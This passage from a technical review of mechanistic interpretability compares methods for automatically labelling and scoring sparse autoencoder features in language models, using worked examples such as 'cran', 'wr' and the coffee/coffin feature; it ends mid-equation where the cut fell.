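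The instructions to the labelling model suit some kinds of feature better than others. Paulo and colleagues tell it to summarise patterns and not to concentrate on giving examples of important tokens. One worked example in their prompt marks phrases such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the sample answer is that the feature fires on common idioms in text with a positive sentiment. This approach works for abstract features, but the best label for a feature that fires on "lock" is an example of the important token.

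Automatic labels also tend to be wordy. In Boggust and colleagues' tests, the median label was 139 characters long with the 20-passage method and 55 with the five-passage one. One feature fires on the number "54", but its label also mentions years, times and numeric references associated with events. This wordiness makes it more likely that extra words in other labels, such as "related proper nouns" in the label for "Gordon", are padding.

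Unnecessary detail in a label can mislead people about what activates a feature. Boggust and colleagues gave labels to 24 AI experts and asked them to write phrases that would activate each feature, plus one near miss that wouldn't. One feature fires on variants of "expected to", but its label also included the detail that the phrase indicates anticipation. One participant relied on this detail and wrote a near miss about someone who doesn't know what the phrase "expected to" means, but the feature fired strongly on it.

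### Token lists and rules

Labelling a feature with a list of tokens avoids padding. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* makes such lists from a feature's weights, using a measure based on cosine similarity. The reader still has to find the pattern in the list, but the list doesn't include a labelling model's interpretation.

A rule goes further, because a program can apply it to new text. *N2G* (2023) and its successor *Neuron to Graph* (2023) were early attempts to produce such rules for individual neurons. The method trims passages that activate the neuron, creates variations on them, and turns the results into a graph of token sequences. In one example, the neuron fires on "except" when any of several specific tokens comes before it. The graph predicts an activation for every token in a new text, so researchers can compare its predictions directly with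 the neuron's real activations, without needing a judge to interpret a written description.

According to Shu and colleagues, later researchers applied the trimming step to autoencoder features, keeping the shortest version of each passage that still produced at least half the original activation. Trimming found more of the text on which a feature fires than using untrimmed passages did, but it also produced more false alarms.

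Graphs of this kind work well for features that respond to single tokens or short sequences. They are more cumbersome for a feature that responds to tokens starting with L, because a graph built from tokens would have to list every such token in the vocabulary.

Semantic regexes are a more recent kind of rule, which Boggust and colleagues tested on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. They are named after regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. A labelling model writes each rule from three building blocks. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches the forms of one word, and a "field" matches a category of meaning. For "color", the symbol matches only "color", the lexeme also matches "colors" and "coloring", and the field matches "red" and "blue". The model can put blocks in sequence, offer alternatives or restrict a block to one kind of context. The wordy label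 for "54" becomes `[:symbol 54:]`.

The building blocks come from a manual survey of thousands of features on Neuronpedia, and they correspond closely to the kinds of feature in small dictionaries. For instance, a symbol with a context describes "the" in mathematics. The rules are also more stable than sentences. Boggust and colleagues labelled 60 GPT-2 features five times each, using a different sample of passages each time. The semantic regexes were identical 33.6 per cent of the time, while labels from the five-passage method were identical 12.2 per cent of the time and those from the 20-passage method never were. This comparison favours short rules, because a long sentence is less likely to be repeated exactly.

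The language has no element for part of a word. To write "words starting with L", a labelling model would have to treat a spelling pattern as a category of meaning. The definition of a symbol also doesn't specify whether "fruit" includes "Fruit", which Boggust and colleagues acknowledge leads to inconsistent rules.

### Labels from a feature's output

All the methods based on passages describe what activates a feature. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) instead label features by their effects on the model's output. Their first method, VocabProj, applies the logit lens to the feature's vector to find the 50 tokens it most promotes and the 50 it most suppresses. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from these tokens. Finding the tokens takes only one matrix multiplication and requires no passages.

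The second, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens, sets the feature to a high activation, and averages the change in each token's logit. The labelling model then receives the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most. Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange therefore includes the feature's effects through later layers.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested these methods on four models, including GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. Labels from passages better predicted what activates a feature, while labels from promoted tokens better predicted its effect on the model's writing. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually worked best. For one feature, the passages were about business and competition and the promoted tokens were about war. Together they suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither list would show alone.

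Some features are hard to describe except by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma-2-9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, although the text that activates it follows no simple pattern.

For many token-level features, however, an output label doesn't identify the word that triggers the feature. TokenChange could easily produce the label "school" for the Gemma feature that fires on "primary", which would describe the feature's effect but not its trigger. VocabProj also handles common words poorly, because their output vectors are often long and score highly for many unrelated features. Shu and colleagues describe a correction that gives these words less weight.

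A newer method has the language model describe a feature's vector directly. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert the decoder vector into a model's internal state and train the later layers to describe it in words. They report that this works for features outside the training set and for separately trained dictionaries. But a label based only on the decoder can't reflect exceptions that are in the encoder, so a feature that fires on words starting with S but not on "short" would still be labelled "words starting with S".

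### Revising a label

Some recent methods test a label by looking for cases that might refute it. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) argues that automatic labels tend to be too broad and ignore that a feature may have several meanings. Random passages rarely reveal that a label is too broad. If a feature fires only on "Gordon" but is labelled "surnames", it won't fire on a random passage about gardening, which is consistent with the label. A passage about someone with the surname Graham would expose the error, because the feature wouldn't fire there either.

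Ma and colleagues therefore search for sentences that closely resemble those that activate the feature but don't activate it. They also write each label as a set of components, so that it can list both meanings of a feature that has two. They refine the label step by step through a branching series of candidates.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, apply a similar idea to features that supposedly represent reasoning. A feature with an abstract label may actually respond to particular words that often accompany reasoning. To test this, they insert the suspected words into other text to see whether the words alone activate the feature. They also have a language model write counterexamples.

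### One "cran" feature, several labels

The "cran" feature from GPT-2 layer 7 shows how much a feature's label can depend on the labelling method. Gerasimov and colleagues' labelling model produced the label "cran" followed by a letter, as in "cranberries" and "cranium". That label is real, but the rest of this comparison is hypothetical. Suppose that the tokenizer splits most words that start with "cran" after those four letters but keeps "crane" whole, and that the feature has the following activations.

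| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| a jar of cranberry sauce | 9 |
| a bowl of cranberries | 8 |
| a fracture of the cranium | 4 |
| the cranial nerves | 3 |
| every nook and cranny | 1 |
| a crane on a building site | 0 |

If cranberries are also common enough in the text to fill all 20 top places, the methods might produce these labels.

| Method | Illustrative label |
|---|---|
| Person, top 20 passages | Cranberries |
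| Person, whole range | "cran" at the start of a word |
| Language model, top five passages | References to cranberries and foods made from them |
| Language model, whole range | Words related to cranberries or the skull |
| Graph of tokens | The token "cran", whatever comes before it |
| Semantic regex, whole range | `[:symbol cran:]` |
| Promoted tokens | Berries and the endings of anatomical words |

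The labels from top passages would predict the two strongest rows but miss the next three. The label about cranberries or the skull gets every row right except "cranny", but it would also wrongly predict that the feature fires on "skull". The person who read the whole range found the letters "cran" but would expect "crane" to activate the feature, as would anyone who relied on the real label, since "crane" is "cran" followed by a letter. The graph gets all six rows right, because "crane" is a different token from "cran". The semantic regex would too, but only if its user took "cran" to mean a whole token, which the language doesn't specify.

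The promoted tokens would probably include "berry", "berries" and "ium", which complete words starting with "cran". A labelling model given only this list could easily write about fruit and anatomy without mentioning "cran". In layer 7 the list might also be mostly noise, as it was for Riggs's dollar feature.

The effect of revising a label would depend on where the counterexamples came from. A sentence about blueberry sauce, which is close in meaning to one about cranberry sauce, would rule out the label "berries". It would not correct "cranberries", which is too narrow, because only a passage where the feature fires unexpectedly, such as the one about the cranium, can show that. The crane example would correct "cran at the start of a word", but a search for sentences with similar meanings would be unlikely to find it because it resembles the other examples only in spelling.

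### Why labelling models miss shared letters

Paulo and colleagues report a real case much like the invented one. Given the examples that activated a feature most strongly, their labelling model described it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Given examples from the whole range of activation strengths, it described the feature as words for separation, such as buffers, zones and cushions, or colloquialisms such as "buff", "buffs" and the name "Buffy".

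The second label is better and scored much higher in tests. But "words starting with buff" would be shorter and would cover all the "buff" words, though it would be incomplete if the feature also fires on "zone" and "cushion". The labelling model was given the evidence but still described two groups of meanings.

One reason may be that a labelling model receives text as tokens rather than letters, and its tokenizer may not split words where GPT-2's does. If its tokens for "cranberries" and "cranium" have no piece in common, it has to recall how each word is spelled before it can detect that they start the same way. Modern models have learned a good deal about spelling, but nothing in passages about cranberry sauce and the skull prompts them to use it.

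The format of the examples could make a pattern in the tokens easier or harder for a model to notice. In the token list that Bills and colleagues introduced, "cran" has its own entry, so the fragment is obvious. In marked passages, brackets enclose the first four letters of "cranberries", and a model may read the whole word and ignore the position of the brackets. For a feature that fires on whole tokens, such as "Lagos", "lemon" and "legal", neither format isolates the shared first letter.

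Many of Gerasimov and colleagues' labels name a fragment correctly, so labelling models can find spelling patterns. But the models can also name a pattern that isn't there, as in the label about double letters, which didn't fit most of its own examples. A simple aid would be an alphabetical list of every token on which the feature fires, with the feature's average activation on each. Neither of the two formats Boggust and colleagues describe includes such a list.

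### Coffee and coffins

The best-known example of this kind of error is a feature labelled "references to coffee" that also fires on "coffin". In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found it in layer 29 of Llama-3.1-8B, as feature 30028 of the LlamaScope dictionary. They conclude that it represents the token "coff" rather than the concept of coffee.

Their evidence is two small tests. In the first, they wrote a passage of five sentences, two about a coffee shop and three about coffins. The feature fired on the "coff" in both "coffee" and "coffin". In the second, they gave the model an unfinished sentence about a funeral, at which five people "lowered the". The model continued with "coffin". When they pushed the feature strongly in the negative direction, the model wrote "casket" instead.

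The first test found a clear counterexample, which is enough to show that the label "references to coffee" is incomplete. It doesn't show that the replacement label is right, because two words fit many possible rules. The researchers don't report tests with "coffers" or "scoff", which would show whether the letters matter and whether they have to come first. It would also help to know how the tokenizer splits the two words. If both contain the same "coff" token, this is an ordinary single-token feature, but if "coffee" is a token of its own, the feature groups different tokens by their spelling.

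The second test is weaker. It used one prompt and one completion, and did not compare the result with the effect of pushing an unrelated feature equally hard. "Casket" is a natural alternative to "coffin", so a less specific disturbance might have had the same result. Layer 29 is also close to the output, where many of Llama's features promote particular tokens. The change from "coffin" to "casket" therefore suggests that the feature helps the model write "coff", but provides little evidence about which words activate it.

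Ronge and colleagues didn't measure how often the feature fires on each word in ordinary text, so the label could still be right most of the time. That would also explain how the feature got its label. If the feature fires on "coffee" 20 times as often as on "coffin", five activating passages chosen at random have a 78 per cent chance of including no cases of "coffin". The chance is 38 per cent with 20 passages and 14 per cent with 40. If the feature also fires more weakly on "coffin", the passages that activate it most strongly might never include that word.

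A larger sample doesn't guarantee a better label. Ronge and colleagues list more than 150 features of the same model whose labels mention coffee. One of them, in layer 1, is labelled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins". The labelling model's examples evidently included both words, but it described them as two topics, so the label, read literally, would also cover words such as "espresso" and "funeral".

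The same researchers found a second case in layer 18, a feature labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts. In a passage full of similar words, it also fired on "moral" and "morsels". When they amplified it, the model continued "My day starts" with "in the morning" and kept repeating "morning", but did not mention Morocco. This is better evidence for a spelling feature because it involves more words, but it is uncertain which letters the feature detects, since it also seemed to fire on tokens that contain "or" but not "mor".

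Ronge and colleagues argue that such cases undermine the claim that autoencoders produce interpretable features, because the aim was to find human concepts rather than strings of characters. But a feature for "coff" would be easy to understand if it were labelled as one, so these examples are stronger evidence against the labels than against the features.

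## How labels are scored

A label is a prediction about when a feature fires, so researchers can score it by checking how often it is right. Usually a second language model, the judge, is given the label but no activations, and predicts what the feature does on new texts. Scoring methods differ in what the judge predicts and which texts it is given. For token-level features, the choice of texts often matters more.

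### Simulation

Bills and colleagues scored their neuron labels by simulation. The judge predicts how strongly the neuron activates on every token of a text, and the score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions $s_t$ and the real activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})(a_t-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ are averages over all the tokens in the test. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means no linear relationship.

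In simulation, a label scores higher when it leads the judge to the right tokens, but the score doesn't show whether a bad label is too broad or too narrow. Suppose a feature fires equally strongly on 10 tokens out of 640. The correlation is 0.70 whether the label makes the judge pick those 10 tokens and 10 others, or only five of the 10.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used simulation to test whether autoencoder features are easier to explain than other directions in a model's activations. GPT-4 labelled each feature from five strongly activating 64-token fragments of web text. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on ten other fragments of the same length, five strongly activating and five random.

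One comparison, on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, used 150 autoencoder features and 150 directions from each of four other sources. The four sources were the individual entries of the vector (the closest thing the residual stream has to neurons), random directions, and two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. In the early layers, the autoencoder's features scored far higher than all four. The lead shrank with depth, and independent component analysis did about as well in layer 4. In the last layer, the features were barely better than the alternatives.

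Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features in later layers may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the output. They also note that language models at the time had trouble finding patterns that depend on the previous or next token rather than the current one. In MLP layers, many features scored higher than neurons, but in some dictionaries more than half of the features fired too rarely to be scored.

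Even in the early layers, individual scores were modest. One feature in layer 1, labelled as the letter "W" and words beginning with "w", scored 0.55. It is unclear from this score whether the label is incomplete, the feature doesn't activate on some of these words, or GPT-3.5 predicted badly from a good label. Scores also fell considerably when the researchers used only random fragments, partly because few of those contain a strong activation.

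### Detection

Sparse features are zero on nearly all tokens, so Paulo and colleagues argue that a good label should mainly predict whether a feature fires at all. In their detection test, the judge reads a whole text and answers yes or no. With $M$ test texts, the score is the judge's accuracy:

$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

Here $y_m$ is 1 if the feature fires anywhere in text $m$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's answer, and the bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise.

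Detection is also much cheaper. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each with Llama 70B costs $588 by detection. Simulation costs about $3,600 in its cheapest form and $18,700 otherwise. The cheapest form needs token probabilities, which the leading closed models don't provide.

The test uses 100 texts that activate the feature and 100 that don't. The activating texts include 10 from each tenth of the range of activation strengths. A judge who gives the same answer for every text scores 0.5, and labels assigned to features at random had a median score of 0.51. Real labels for a dictionary of 131,000 features in Gemma-2-9B had a median of 0.74. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports a median of 0.75 for a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B.

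*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of eight tests for autoencoders, uses a shorter version. It scores 1,000 features per autoencoder, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 14 texts per feature. Two of the texts are among the feature's strongest examples, two come from a sample weighted by activation strength, and 10 are random. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), each text is 21 tokens long, and the feature counts as firing if its activation exceeds 1 per cent of the highest value among its strongest examples.

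The two versions have very different baselines. Random texts rarely activate a sparse feature, so in SAEBench a judge that always answers no will usually get 10 out of 14 right, or 71 per cent. If the label helps the judge identify only the two strongest examples, the score rises to 86 per cent. A score of 75 per cent is therefore respectable in the test of Paulo and colleagues, but in SAEBench it is barely better than always answering no.

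This affects the GPT-2 layer 7 labels from Gerasimov and colleagues, such as "Tor" and "cran", which all passed a 70 per cent cut-off. They adapted SAEBench and describe a different mix of 14 texts, with two that have the strongest activations, 10 sampled with weighting by activation, and two chosen at random. A judge that always answers yes would score about 86 per cent on that mix. With either mix, a judge could pass the cut-off without reading the label, so passing is weak evidence that a label is right.

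### Fuzzing

A detection judge doesn't have to know which token makes the feature fire. For example, the label "injuries to the hand" could score well for a feature that fires only on the word "wrist". Fuzzing, another test from Paulo and colleagues, checks the tokens. Each test text has some tokens marked, either those on which the feature fires or others, and the judge decides whether every marked token fits the label. The score is again accuracy:

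$$F = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{u}_m = u_m]$$

where $u_m$ is 1 if the marks in text $m$ are correct and $\hat{u}_m$ is the judge's answer.

A label can do well on one test and badly on the other. A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-9B fires on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 for fuzzing and 0.43 for detection. The judge could match the verb to the label when the verb was marked, but without the marks it missed sentences that activate the feature and chose others that don't. This is likely to happen when a label names a common kind of token but not the context in which the feature fires, because most texts contain such a token.

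Fuzzing also doesn't test whether the judge can find the right token without help. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the judge had to work out which parts of each address activate the feature.

When people rated 81 labels against the texts, their ratings had the highest rank correlation with fuzzing scores (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

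They also tried two methods that need less compute, but these agreed much less with the human ratings. Surprisal scoring measures how much the label improves a language model's predictions of the text (0.34). Embedding scoring turns the label and the texts into vectors and measures their similarity (0.32). Embedding scoring seems particularly unsuitable for substring labels, because the vectors mostly reflect a text's topic. Intervention scoring is for labels that describe a feature's output. It measures how much the label's probability under a language model rises when the model is given text generated with the feature amplified.

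### Sensitivity

Detection, fuzzing and simulation normally use existing text, which may contain few of the cases that would expose a mistake. A researcher can instead have a language model write new texts that fit the label and check whether the feature fires on them. With $N$ new texts $g_1, \dots, g_N$, the sensitivity is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\max_t f(g_j, t) > 0\big]$$

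where $f(g_j, t)$ is the feature's activation at token $t$ of text $g_j$. If the feature fires on eight of ten new texts, its sensitivity is 0.8.

A low value could mean that the label is bad or that the feature is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, rule out the first possibility by not using a label. They give GPT-4.1 mini a set of 15 excerpts that activate the feature, with the activating tokens marked, and ask it to write similar texts. Ten of the excerpts are the ones that activate the feature most strongly, and the other five come from a sample weighted by activation. They then run 10 of the new texts through the model the autoencoder was trained on to see whether the feature activates. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some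 labels were too general.

The most detailed results are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with a GemmaScope dictionary of about a million features. Most features scored well on sensitivity, but some with excellent labels did not. Of 1,347 features with a SAEBench score of at least 0.9 (at most one mistake in 14 texts), 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24.

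GPT-4.1 mini may have written poor imitations for these features. To check, people compared new texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79 per cent of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of 24 real texts. The imitations therefore seem good, at least to human readers.

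Token position may explain some of the lowest sensitivity scores. In about 30 per cent of generated texts, five or fewer tokens come before the one that should activate the feature, and these texts fail to activate it more often. Eight features had a sensitivity of zero but a label score above 0.9, and Tian and colleagues think early token position may explain three of them.

Average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for GemmaScope dictionaries with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The same trend appeared in seven types of autoencoder, including Matryoshka, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Absorption is one likely cause of the decline.

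These averages cover only features that activated on at least 15 texts in two million tokens and on at least 90 per cent of the shortened excerpts. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled from the largest dictionary met both requirements. A feature for a reasonably common word should pass easily, because a short excerpt is enough to activate it, but a feature that depends on a whole page would often fail. The results therefore represent common token-level features better than features that need a long context.

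### One feature and three labels

In a made-up example, a feature fires on words starting with "wr", most strongly on "wrist", but not on "wrong", which has its own feature. The table shows how a judge who applies each label perfectly would answer in a detection test.

| | Text | Activation | "Words containing wr" | "The word wrist" | "Words starting with wr" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | she sprained her wrist at tennis | 9 | yes | yes | yes |
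| 2 | a plaster cast on his left wrist | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | pass me the smaller wrench | 4 | yes | no (error) | yes |
| 4 | a wreath hung on the door | 3 | yes | no (error) | yes |
| 5 | wrap the bread in foil | 2 | yes | no (error) | yes |
| 6 | the train left an hour late | 0 | no | no | no |
| 7 | prices rose again in March | 0 | no | no | no |
| 8 | a playwright from Dublin | 0 | yes (error) | no | no |
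| 9 | our plans went awry | 0 | yes (error) | no | no |
| 10 | he dialled the same wrong number | 0 | yes (error) | no | yes (error) |

The first label is too broad and the second too narrow, yet both score 7 out of 10. The broad label loses its points on texts that don't activate the feature, and the narrow one on texts that activate it weakly. The third label makes one mistake, on "wrong", which only a list of exceptions would fix, not a better description of the spelling.

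The score also depends on which of these texts the test includes. The last row gives the share of texts fitting each label that activate the feature, treating those texts as new ones written for the label.

| Test | "Words containing wr" | "The word wrist" | "Words starting with wr" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, strongest and random (1, 2, 6, 7) | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Detection, whole range and random (1 to 7) | 7/7 | 4/7 | 7/7 |
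| Detection, all ten | 7/10 | 7/10 | 9/10 |
| Sensitivity | 5/8 | 2/2 | 5/6 |

All three labels get perfect scores if the test has only strong examples and random texts. Adding weaker examples lowers the narrow label's score, but lowering the other two scores requires texts containing "playwright" or "wrong". Sensitivity gives lower scores to the broad label and the exception, but a perfect score to the narrow label because the feature fires on every "wrist". Sensitivity therefore complements detection across the whole range.

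The version without labels could miss the exception too. If the ten strongest excerpts all contain "wrist", GPT-4.1 mini might write mostly about wrists and never use "wrong". Using only a few new texts can also hide exceptions. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that misses an arbitrary 5 per cent of them. If each of ten new texts contained one S-word chosen at random, the feature would still get a perfect score 60 per cent of the time.

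### Random texts are too easy

Most features fire on less than 0.1 per cent of text, so testing a label on random texts rarely reveals that it is too broad, as "surnames" is for the "Gordon" feature. Paulo and colleagues point out that random texts can't show whether a feature fires on a token everywhere or only in one context, because the token is unlikely to appear in them.

The problem is worst for rare tokens. Suppose "wrong" occurs once in 10,000 tokens. SAEBench's ten random texts contain a total of 210 tokens, so the chance that "wrong" appears in any of them is about 2 per cent. With 100 texts of 32 tokens, the chance rises to 27 per cent, but even if the word appears, the mistake would usually lower the score by only one point out of 200.

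Random texts can expose an overly broad label for a very common token like "the", but rarely for "Gordon". If "the" makes up one token in 20, about two thirds of random 21-token texts contain it, so the label "the word 'the'" would score badly for a feature that fires on "the" only in mathematics. Apostrophes are probably somewhere in between. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature for apostrophes in words like "I'll", another for words like "don't", and a third whose removal mainly lowers the prediction of "s". The label "apostrophes" would be too broad for all three, but how much this lowers its score depends on how many of the random texts contain one.

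Better tests would deliberately include difficult texts. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding them through features with similar decoder vectors. For a substring feature, searching for words that share some of its letters would also help, as with "playwright" in the invented test. The decoder-vector method might miss that word because similar vectors needn't reflect similar spelling.

### Strong examples hide narrow labels

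A label written from a feature's strongest examples will score well if the test also uses strong examples. But Paulo and colleagues report a detection score of only 0.74 for the "buffer" label on the full range of activation strengths, compared with 0.93 for the label that also covered "buff" and "Buffy".

SAEBench includes few weakly activating texts. Two of its four activating texts are among the strongest, and it chooses the other two with probability proportional to activation. For the "wr" feature, a text with an activation of 9 would be 4.5 times as likely to be chosen as one with an activation of 2. A narrow label can therefore keep most of its score even if the feature mostly fires weakly on other words.

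### A judge that must spell

A perfect label can still lose points if the judge applies it badly. To apply "words starting with wr", the judge has to check the spelling of every word in the text, although it receives tokens rather than letters. If it missed one "wr" word in five and made no other mistakes, the label would score 0.90 on a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, and about 0.94 with the SAEBench mix. The label "the word wrist" doesn't require this spelling check, so it could lose fewer points this way even though it describes the feature less well.

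Fuzzing makes the task easier by marking the words to check. But if the feature fires on only part of a word, the judge must also work out whether the label is meant to fit the fragment or the whole word. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller judges give lower scores, so scores generally depend on the judge's ability. For labels that name a string, a short program could replace the judge, and the difference between their scores would show how many points the judge lost by misapplying the label.

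### Would the same label get the same score again?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored features in Pythia-160M and an eight-billion-parameter model, Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

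The first variance is between features, and the second is between repeated scores of the same feature. A value near 1 means that differences between features persist when the test is repeated. The researchers call anything below 0.5 poor. They scored detection and fuzzing by AUC, the chance that the judge ranks a correct case above an incorrect one, so their figures can't be compared directly with accuracies.

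| What changed (Pythia-160M) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random draw of activating texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| The source of the texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The model that writes the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

van der Ben and colleagues consider detection the most stable score overall and advise against relying on fuzzing alone, because even rewording a label changes its fuzzing score a lot. That sits awkwardly with fuzzing's good agreement with human ratings, though the two groups used different judges and models. Drawing new activating texts made every score unreliable. With detection, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict.

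Scores from small tests are noisy. If a judge using a label is right 85 per cent of the time, its score has a standard error of about 0.10 on 14 texts and 0.025 on 200. Two features with SAEBench scores of 0.79 and 0.93 differ by only two answers out of 14, so the gap is weak evidence that one is better labelled.

Averages over many features are much steadier than scores for single features. On Pythia-160M, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different sources of text, including Wikipedia and computer code. But averaging reduces only random errors. If randomly chosen texts make the test too easy for features that fire on rare words, or if the judge often misreads spelling, scoring more features won't correct the bias.

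## Are token-level features easier to explain, and why

Label scores averaged over many features are steady enough to compare groups of features. Several research teams have made such comparisons, and their results seem to conflict. Labels for single-token features usually name the right word, and features that respond to the current token score higher than features that track a topic. But labels that mention substrings are most common among the lowest-scoring features. Much of the conflict disappears when whole words are separated from letters and word fragments.

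### Reasons to expect a yes

The most obvious reason is that the rule is short. "Fires on lock" takes three words, while a label for a feature about changing one's mind has to be longer, and each extra word could introduce an error. If brevity helps, cutting a label down to the bare word should not make it worse. That seems right for the feature that fires on "54", whose longer label added only years, times and events.

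A judge can also identify a token-level feature's activations from the token itself. A judge who knows that a feature fires on "lock" can look for that word and ignore the rest of the passage. If this is important, scores should be lower for features that fire on more distinct tokens.

The examples are also quick to check. When "lock" is marked in each of 20 passages, a labeller can see that in seconds and should rarely miss it.

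Finally, a label written from a feature's strongest activations should fit the weaker ones better for token-level features than for abstract ones, because a token-level feature should respond to the same token whether it fires strongly or weakly. A "lock" feature may have an activation of 9 in one passage and 2 in another, but the word is "lock" both times. A feature for conflict might fire strongly on wars and weakly on football matches, and a label based on the strongest passages would then miss the football.

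There is little evidence on this last prediction. The lower scores that Cunningham and colleagues found on random fragments are averages over all kinds of features, so they don't show whether scores fell less for token-level ones. Two features that looked simple from their strongest examples give reason for caution. The dollar feature in Pythia-70M fired weakly on a sum of money, and the "buffer" feature also fired on "Buffy".

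### Does the label contain the word?

Neuronpedia's automatic labels contain the feature's top token (ignoring case) for 64 per cent of the single-token features that Cho and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, compared with 8 per cent of the other features.

The researchers also give the rate at looser and stricter settings of their activation test. Features that pass a strict setting also pass the looser ones, so we can calculate the rate for features that pass a looser setting but fail a stricter one.

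| Features in GPT-2 small | Number | Label contains the top token |
|---|---|---|
| Pass with a gap of 0.4 and purity of 0.7, complete word | 148 | 81% |
| Pass only with a gap of 0.3 and purity of 0.6, complete word | 216 | about 52% |
| Same gap and purity, but not a complete word | 3,863 | about 61% |
| Pass only with a gap of 0.2 and purity of 0.5 | 2,944 | about 39% |

So the more one word dominates, the more often the label names it. This supports the prediction that labellers notice the word.

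Checking whether a label includes the feature's top token is a weak test of the label's quality, though, because a good label for an abstract feature often doesn't need to include that token. If a feature for female words fires most strongly on "Lily", the label "female names and pronouns" is right but counts as a miss. The 8 per cent and the 64 per cent therefore can't be compared as success rates.

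A label can also contain the top token and still be wrong. "References to coffee" would pass for a feature whose top token is "coffee", even if the feature also fires on "coffin". The test doesn't penalize padding either, and a label ten times as long has more chances to include the token.

Short tokens may pass the check by accident. If the check accepts a match inside a longer word, a feature for "in" passes with any label that includes "indicating", and a feature for the fragment "er" passes with "references". This could explain why the 3,863 features that fail the complete-word rule do about as well as whole-word features, so their 61 per cent isn't good evidence that fragments are easy to label.

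The result is also partly circular because of how the features were selected. A feature counts as single-token if one word fills most of the 20 positions where it activates most strongly, and the labelling model works from the strongest passages, so its input nearly always included that word several times. It is therefore surprising that 36 per cent of the labels don't contain the word. Some of these omissions will be harmless, such as a label with "parks" for a top token of "parking", but other labels may replace a plain word with a vague category.

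The 8 per cent figure may obscure more cases of this kind. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35 to 45 per cent of the features in this collection mostly follow one common token, and nearly all of them fail the activation test. If their labels named the token 60 per cent of the time, the rate for the whole comparison group would be above 20 per cent. Either the estimate is much too high, or the labels of many of these features omit their top token.

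### Good scores from a model that has learned nothing

If token identity alone can make features easy to explain, features from an untrained model should score well, because that model still receives tokens. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of each trained model and of three versions with random weights:

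- the model as it was before its training began
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept

A control run of the trained model replaced the embedding with a new random vector every time a token occurred, so "lock" in one sentence and "lock" in the next had unrelated vectors.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and judged the labels for 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained model and the random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Detection results were similar. Label scores also varied little with autoencoder quality. On Pythia-1B, a tiny dictionary with four active features per token reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard one, but its labels scored about the same.

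The control shows that the scores depend on each token having a consistent vector. The control lacks these vectors, and its labels fail even though its network is trained. Labels succeed for the random versions, which have consistent token vectors but no training. Even the version with random embeddings does well, so the embeddings don't need to contain anything the model learned about words.

Random layers don't destroy this information. Suppose that the input vectors are sparse combinations of fixed directions, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where few entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are nonzero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

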